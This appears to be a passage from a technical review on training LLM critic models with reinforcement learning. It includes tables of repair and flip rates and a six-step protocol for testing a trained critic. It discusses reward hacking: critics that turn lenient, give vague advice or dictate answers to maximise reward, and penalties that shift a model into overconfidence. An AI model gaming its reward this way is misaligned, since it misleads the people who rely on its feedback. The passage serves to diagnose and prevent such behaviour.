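| Critic | HotpotQA, corrected | HotpotQA, harmed | HotpotQA, accuracy | Natural Questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.6% | 51.6% |
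| Untrained | 2.6 | 23.1 | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| First stage only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| Both stages | 28.2 | 1.8 | 50.6% | 57.5% |

The first stage nearly eliminated harmful edits on HotpotQA, but it also eliminated most corrections. Accuracy after this stage was only 0.2 points higher than with no critic, much the same result as a critic that almost never intervenes would give. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, corrections fell from 2.9 to 0.3 and harmful edits from 4.3 to 0.5.

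The second stage adds rewards for naming the same location, reason and fix as the reference critique, but only if the verdict is right. It doesn't check whether the actor's revision succeeds. If these rewards add an average of $D$ for a correct objection and nothing for a correct endorsement, the threshold falls to $1.7/(2.5+D)$, which is 0.49 when $D = 1$. The critic would then lose much of the caution it learned in the first stage. Harmful edits did rise again, from 0.9 to 1.8 on HotpotQA and from 0.5 to 4.0 on Natural Questions.

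The 28.2 is hard to believe as reported. Even if it is a share of the *wrong* answers, accuracy on HotpotQA should have risen by more than 13 points, but it rose by 2. According to another table in the paper, the trained critic detected 16.7% of wrong answers and the actor corrected 38.9% of all wrong answers. This is possible only if the actor also revised many answers that the critic hadn't called incorrect.

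The detection rates fit the accuracies better, and they show what the finished critic gave up.

| Critic | Wrong answers detected, HotpotQA | Right answers flagged, HotpotQA | Wrong answers detected, five benchmarks | Right answers flagged, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.1% | 17.0% | 33.1% | 12.9% |
| Trained | 16.7% | 5.0% | 17.7% | 4.6% |

For every 100 HotpotQA answers, the critic made about six fewer false alarms and about seven fewer correct objections. If the quality of the feedback stays the same, this change raises accuracy only if $b$ is at least 1.2 times $h$. On average over the five benchmarks, $d'$, which measures how well the critic separates right from wrong answers, rose only from 0.69 to 0.76, so the main change was again in the critic's willingness to object. On HotpotQA, the benchmark the critic trained on, $d'$ rose more, from 0.43 to 0.68.

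The matrix may not be the only cause of this caution. The critic's training algorithm, GRPO, cancels the difference between 1.7 and 0.8 when a group contains only "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts on one answer. Xiao and colleagues also mention that the actor had already trained on these questions. It probably answered them correctly more often than the test questions, and a high share of right answers would by itself favour endorsement.

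The finished critic raised accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 3.0 points on average. Some of this gain may come from the revision prompt, which tells the actor to check each criticism and ignore any it can't support. The 2.0-point gain on HotpotQA is also close to the noise, since two runs of the *same* retrained actor differed by 1.8 points in a separate comparison. The 5.9-point gain on Natural Questions is more convincing.

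### Whether the pressure moves elsewhere

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general danger. When a designer stops a reward from favouring one unwanted habit, training may strengthen another that is correlated with it. The experiments cover reward models, which score text, and the models trained on those scores, but not critics that write feedback for an actor.

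In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for long responses. They compared three penalty sizes, including zero, with four training runs each. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a designer who checked only MMLU and response length would have thought the penalty worked. The model's tendency to give in to users didn't reliably change either.

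A flip penalty could have a similar effect on a critic, with vague advice taking the place of confidence. Suppose that precise hints repair 25% of wrong answers and spoil 15% of right ones, while "check your work" repairs 15% and spoils 5%. For an answer with a 60% chance of being wrong, the choices are worth:

| Feedback | $r_{\text{refine}}$ | $r_{\text{refine}}$, $\mu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the answer | 0 | 0 |
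| "Check your work" | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Precise hint | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The figures are gains over endorsing the answer. Precise hints earn the most reward without the penalty, but vague advice earns the most with it, even though precise hints still lead to more right answers. The critic still objects, so counting its verdicts wouldn't reveal the change. The penalty could also favour dictated solutions if the critic solves the problem reliably enough that its solutions rarely turn a right answer wrong. The penalties for generic feedback in *CRITIC-R1* address vague advice but not dictated solutions.

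The loss of repairs in *CRITIC-R1* doesn't require this explanation, because a higher threshold for objecting removes correct and mistaken objections together. Lamparth and colleagues call a penalty an overcorrection when it goes too far and lowers true performance without strengthening another bad habit. They found that published corrections for length bias can also backfire. One reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over five reward models. When the corrected models picked the best of several answers, one model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 3.6 points.

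They also prove that scores on a fixed collection of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. The outcome depends on what the model writes after training, and the same corrected reward can succeed with one starting model and fail with another. Evaluating a critic trained with a flip penalty would likewise require examining its new critiques and the revisions that follow, including how specific the advice is and how often it contains the answer. Neither *CRITIC-R1* nor *ProCrit* reports those two measures before and after training, so the claim that penalising flips makes critics vaguer remains a prediction.

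## Testing which habits a trained critic has learned

A cautious critic and a reckless one can leave the actor equally accurate, so final accuracy can't identify a critic's habits. The six tests below can distinguish the two. All six should use the same first answers, on questions the critic did not train on. The tester should also run them on the critic as it was before reinforcement learning, to avoid attributing to the reward a habit the critic already had.

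### Step 1: Verdicts on right and wrong answers

The tester measures verdict accuracy separately on right and wrong answers. Suppose training raises the share of right answers a critic endorses from 80% to 90%, but lowers the share of wrong answers it catches from 60% to 42%. Its $d'$, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, stays at about 1.1, so the critic has only become more lenient. Its overall verdict accuracy falls from 72.0% to 70.8% if 60% of the test answers are right, but rises from 78.0% to 85.2% if 90% are right, so on a test with mostly right answers the leniency can look like better judgement.

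Gains in both classes indicate better judgement, while a gain in one and a loss in the other indicates that the critic has mainly changed how readily it objects.

Overall verdict accuracy is still useful if the tester measures it at the base rate of correct answers expected in use and compares it with the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. The correction-only critic of Xi and colleagues endorsed nearly every answer on TheoremQA, but a tester who used only MATH-500 could easily have missed this. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the actor, the critic's verdicts on MATH-500 were right 84.8% of the time, and endorsing every answer would have been right 84.6% of the time.

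If the share of wrong answers in the test set differs from the share in use, the tester can reweight the critic's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers to match. This works only if the test questions are about as difficult as those in use, because wrong answers to hard questions are often more convincing.

### Step 2: Repairs and harmful flips

Next, the actor revises its answers, and the tester counts how many stay right, stay wrong, change from wrong to right, and change from right to wrong. *RealCritic* (2025) judges a critique by whether the solution written after it is right. That is closer to what a user wants than verdict accuracy, but in a single accuracy figure, the answers a critique fixes still offset the ones it spoils.

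Suppose an actor gives 1,000 first answers, 600 of them right. Critic A corrects 30 of the wrong answers and makes 6 of the right ones wrong. Critic B corrects 90 and makes 66 wrong. Both critics produce a net gain of 24 right answers, which brings accuracy to 62.4%. But A corrects 7.5% of the wrong answers and makes 1% of the right ones wrong, while B's rates are 22.5% and 11%. The last two columns show the results of applying these rates to an easier set, where 900 of the first answers are right.

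| Outcome | A, 600 right at first | B, 600 right at first | A, 900 right at first | B, 900 right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 30 | 90 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Still wrong | 370 | 310 | 92.5 | 77.5 |
| Kept right | 594 | 534 | 891 | 801 |
| Spoiled | 6 | 66 | 9 | 99 |
| Accuracy after revision | 62.4% | 62.4% | 89.85% | 82.35% |

On the easier set, A is 7.5 points better than B, although both now do worse than using no critic. A raises accuracy only when fewer than about 88% of the first answers are right, and B only when fewer than about 67% are. B would be the better critic on a set where fewer than 60% of the first answers are right.

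High flip and repair rates together indicate a fault-finding critic. Low rates of both, as with A, can mean either that the critic is lenient or that its advice is poor, and the tester needs the verdicts from step 1 to tell which. A is lenient if it objects to only a tenth of the wrong answers, but its advice is poor if it objects to most of them and the actor still repairs only 7.5%.

Estimating a flip rate precisely also requires many right answers. Even with 600, A's 6 flips are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.2%. With only 20, a single flip would change the measured rate by five percentage points.

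Repairs and flips also cancel out in practice. *ReCrit* includes a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on preferences between answers. Its accuracy on chemistry questions was 61.5% both before and after criticism, even though 3.5% of all answers went from wrong to right and another 3.5% went from right to wrong. The repair rate was therefore 9% of the initially wrong answers, and the flip rate was 6% of the initially right ones.

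Open-ended answers can't be marked right or wrong, but a tester can still record whether each revision is better, unchanged or worse. *CriticGen* (2026) does this separately for each item of a scoring rubric. Feedback from its trained critic improved 73.2% of cases and worsened 6.7%, compared with 69.5% and 10.8% for the Qwen2.5-7B model it started from. The paper also reports that 93.3% of cases did not get worse with the trained critic, but this measure is not enough on its own, because a critic that never suggests a change would score 100%.

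### Step 3: Advice with the true verdict supplied

To test the advice by itself, the tester lets the oracle judge the first answers and sends only the wrong ones for revision. Wrong answers then get revised even if the critic would have accepted them, and the critic's false alarms can't spoil right answers. If training has improved the critic's verdicts but the repair rate in this test is no higher than before training, the critic has probably learned to judge answers better but not to give better advice.

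Xi and colleagues ran their oracle test on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA. Every critic led to higher final accuracy with the oracle than without it, and the two-stage critic remained the best. The approximate figures below for Qwen2.5-3B are calculated from the repair rates given earlier.

| Critic | MATH, own verdicts | MATH, true verdicts | GSM8K, own verdicts | GSM8K, true verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
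| Correction reward only | 46.1% | about 50% | 70.6% | about 72% |
| Two-stage | 48.6% | about 53% | 75.9% | about 79% |

The two-stage critic's lead stayed at least as large on both benchmarks when the oracle supplied the verdicts. It should have shrunk if the critic had been better only at judging. On GSM8K, true verdicts raised the correction-only critic's result by only about 1.5 points, so poor advice probably limited it more than poor verdicts did. Xi and colleagues conclude that learning to judge also made the two-stage critic's feedback more helpful.

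Xi and colleagues don't specify whether the critic was given the true verdict before it wrote its feedback, so some of the two-stage critic's lead could come from better judgement of the answers. A tester can settle this by telling the critic that the answer is wrong and asking only for feedback. But a critic that wasn't trained on such messages may respond to them oddly, so it is worth running the test both with and without the message.

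Another useful test is whether the critique blames the right step. Tang and colleagues used ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which the first wrong step, if any, is known. Another model read each solution and its critique, but not the problem, and reported which step the critique blamed. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without critic training scored 49.7 on average, and the trained critic scored 68.0. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a critic that endorses everything gets zero. Tang and colleagues give no score for the critic after its verdict stage alone, so the gain can't be credited to one reward or the other.

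### Step 4: The critique against a plain retry

Some wrong answers become right on any second attempt. To find out what the critique adds, the tester takes the answers that the critic objected to and has the actor revise each of them three times from the same starting point:

- with no comment, only a request for another attempt;
- with the generic message "check your work and correct any mistakes";
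- with the critique.

All three versions use the same answers, so the critic gets no credit for choosing which answers to revise. If the critique repairs no more answers than the generic message, its advice is effectively vague, even if it looks detailed. If it repairs more but also makes more right answers wrong, it may be listing too many possible faults or prescribing needless changes. In the prompted models of Cupiał and colleagues, a bare instruction to revise accounted for about half of the best critic's gain, so this control can change the conclusion considerably.

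Testing both versions on the same answers also makes small differences easier to detect. Only answers that one version repairs and the other doesn't contribute to the difference. If the critique repairs 40 answers that the generic message doesn't, and the reverse happens for 20, the difference of 20 is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, however many answers both versions repair.

A very large gain on the second attempt is suspect because it can come from corrected formatting, and Cupiał and colleagues report it separately for this reason. An actor that had the right number but left out the required box would count as repaired after any message.

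A critic also uses extra computation, which the actor could have spent on more attempts. One round takes roughly three generations, for the answer, the critique and the revision, so a fair baseline is the most common answer among three attempts. Xi and colleagues made this comparison on MATH with Qwen2.5-7B. With their two-stage critic, the actor reached 58.4% accuracy. An actor that was itself trained by reinforcement learning, but had no critic, reached 52.4% with three answers and 56.8% with twelve.

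A fourth version of the message, the critique with its verdict deleted, can show whether the actor is responding to the criticism or just to being told it was wrong. In a small test in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 changed none of their correct answers to wrong ones when the critique didn't include a sentence saying they had evaluated incorrectly.

Reading the critiques also helps, but the choice of sample matters. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference solutions and 600 critiques that had led to a repair. GPT-4o found a correct verdict in 96.2% of the critiques and rated 93.3% as high-quality. A correction reward would have given full reward to the remaining 40 or so that were not rated high-quality. The sample also leaves out critiques that failed to fix a wrong answer or that spoiled a right one, and most of the bad critiques should be among these. A better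 sample would include all four transitions.

### Step 5: The critique with the answer removed

A critic can pass step 4 by telling the actor the solution. The tester therefore removes any leaked answers from the critiques and has the actor revise again. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) counts any explicit statement of the true answer as leakage. It scans each message after the model writes it and masks the words that reveal the answer.

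For a critic without the oracle, the search should cover every final answer it proposes, including wrong ones, because a critic that dictates solutions will often dictate bad ones. Masking only the correct answers would remove its successes but keep its mistakes, making it look worse than it is.

Masking can also reduce the number of repairs by making a sentence hard to follow. To measure this effect, the tester can mask an equally long passage elsewhere in the critique. Suppose critic B's 90 repairs fall to 85 when that passage is masked and to 50 when the answers are masked instead. About 35 of the repairs then depended on seeing the answer, which would be a clear sign of dictation.

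The alternative is to discard leaking critiques. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) analysed its results with and without them. Ordinary feedback led to the most accurate revisions in both analyses, but two of the differences between feedback styles were no longer statistically significant without the leaking critiques. Discarding also complicates comparisons between critics, because a critic mostly leaks answers to questions it can solve, so the remaining questions are harder for it than the original set.

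Both methods miss critiques that stop just short of the answer. To find these, the tester can give each critique to another model without the question or the first answer. If that model can often work out the final answer, the critiques contain most of a solution. Good hints also contain parts of solutions, so the tester should compare the result with that for critiques the critic wrote before training.

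### Step 6: A different actor

The last test repeats steps 2 and 4 with actors that the critic didn't train with, ideally a weaker one, a stronger one and one from another model family. A critic that beats the generic message with its training actor but not with the others has probably adapted its advice to that one model. When Xie and colleagues replaced their programming critic's usual actor with GPT-4o, the critic helped on one benchmark but not clearly on the others.

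A correction reward doesn't penalise a false alarm that the actor ignores, so the flip rate can be low even when the critic often objects to right answers. Suppose a critic objects to 30% of right answers and its training actor accepts one in twenty of these objections. The flip rate is then only 1.5%. With an actor that accepts half of them, the same critic would spoil 15% of the right answers. If the flip rate rises sharply with an actor that accepts more objections, this suggests that it was low in training because the actor ignored bad objections.

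Xi and colleagues tested their two-stage 7-billion-parameter critic with two other actors. The last column shows the net gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Actor and benchmark | First answers right | After revision | Verdict accuracy | Net gain per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training actor, MATH | 45.7% | 58.4% | 85.2% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.0% | 13% |
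| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 79.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 6% |

The critic's verdicts still scored well above a baseline of endorsing every answer, but it helped the new actors much less. Its advice may have suited the training actor best. It's also possible that the few answers a stronger actor gets wrong are harder to fix, or that the training actor did better because it had learned to follow critiques. Having each actor retry without a critique would help separate these explanations. So would counting harmful flips, which Xi and colleagues don't report for the new actors.

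We can't answer this question with a test that uses only the critic's verdicts. Tang and colleagues used their critic to filter stronger models' answers before a majority vote. With 32 answers per problem, this raised the accuracy of QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, by 1.5 points. The result is good evidence that the verdicts transfer to stronger models, but it doesn't test the critic's advice, because QwQ never read it.

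Testing a critic with one extra actor may not be enough, because the best critic can depend on the actor. In the experiments of Cupiał and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B was the best critic for ten of thirteen actors on Omni-MATH. On the language puzzles, five different models were each the best critic for at least one actor, and none was best for more than five.

### From symptom to remedy

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so it is best to change one thing at a time and repeat the tests. In the last column, "no" means no published experiment seems to have trained critics with the change.

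| Symptom | Probable cause | Change in reward or data | Tested on critics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses most wrong answers (step 1) | Leniency from before training, or a correction reward that favours endorsing | Add a verdict reward | Yes. Xi and colleagues reduced leniency but did not remove it |
| Objects to nearly everything (step 1) | Verdict reward with mostly wrong training answers | Use equal numbers of right and wrong answers | Yes. It worked for Yang, Guo and colleagues, and Yang, Wang and colleagues found a smaller benefit |
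| Many repairs but many harmful flips (step 2) | Correction reward that gives little weight to right answers | Add a verdict reward, or penalise flips if the algorithm preserves the penalty | Verdict reward: yes, by Xi and colleagues. Flip penalty: *ReCrit* tested it only on the model that answers |
| Good verdicts but few repairs when the true verdict is supplied (step 3) | Reward for verdicts only | Add a correction reward after the verdict stage | Yes. Tang and colleagues found gains of one to two points with equal training |
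| No better than "check your work" (step 4) | Correction reward that also pays for lucky retries | Train on answers that the actor rarely repairs alone | No |
| Far fewer repairs with answers masked (step 5) | Correction reward that pays for dictated solutions | Mask answers during training, or penalise leaks | No |
| Little help, or many more flips, with another actor (step 6) | Training with a single actor | Train with several actors that differ in skill and obedience | No |
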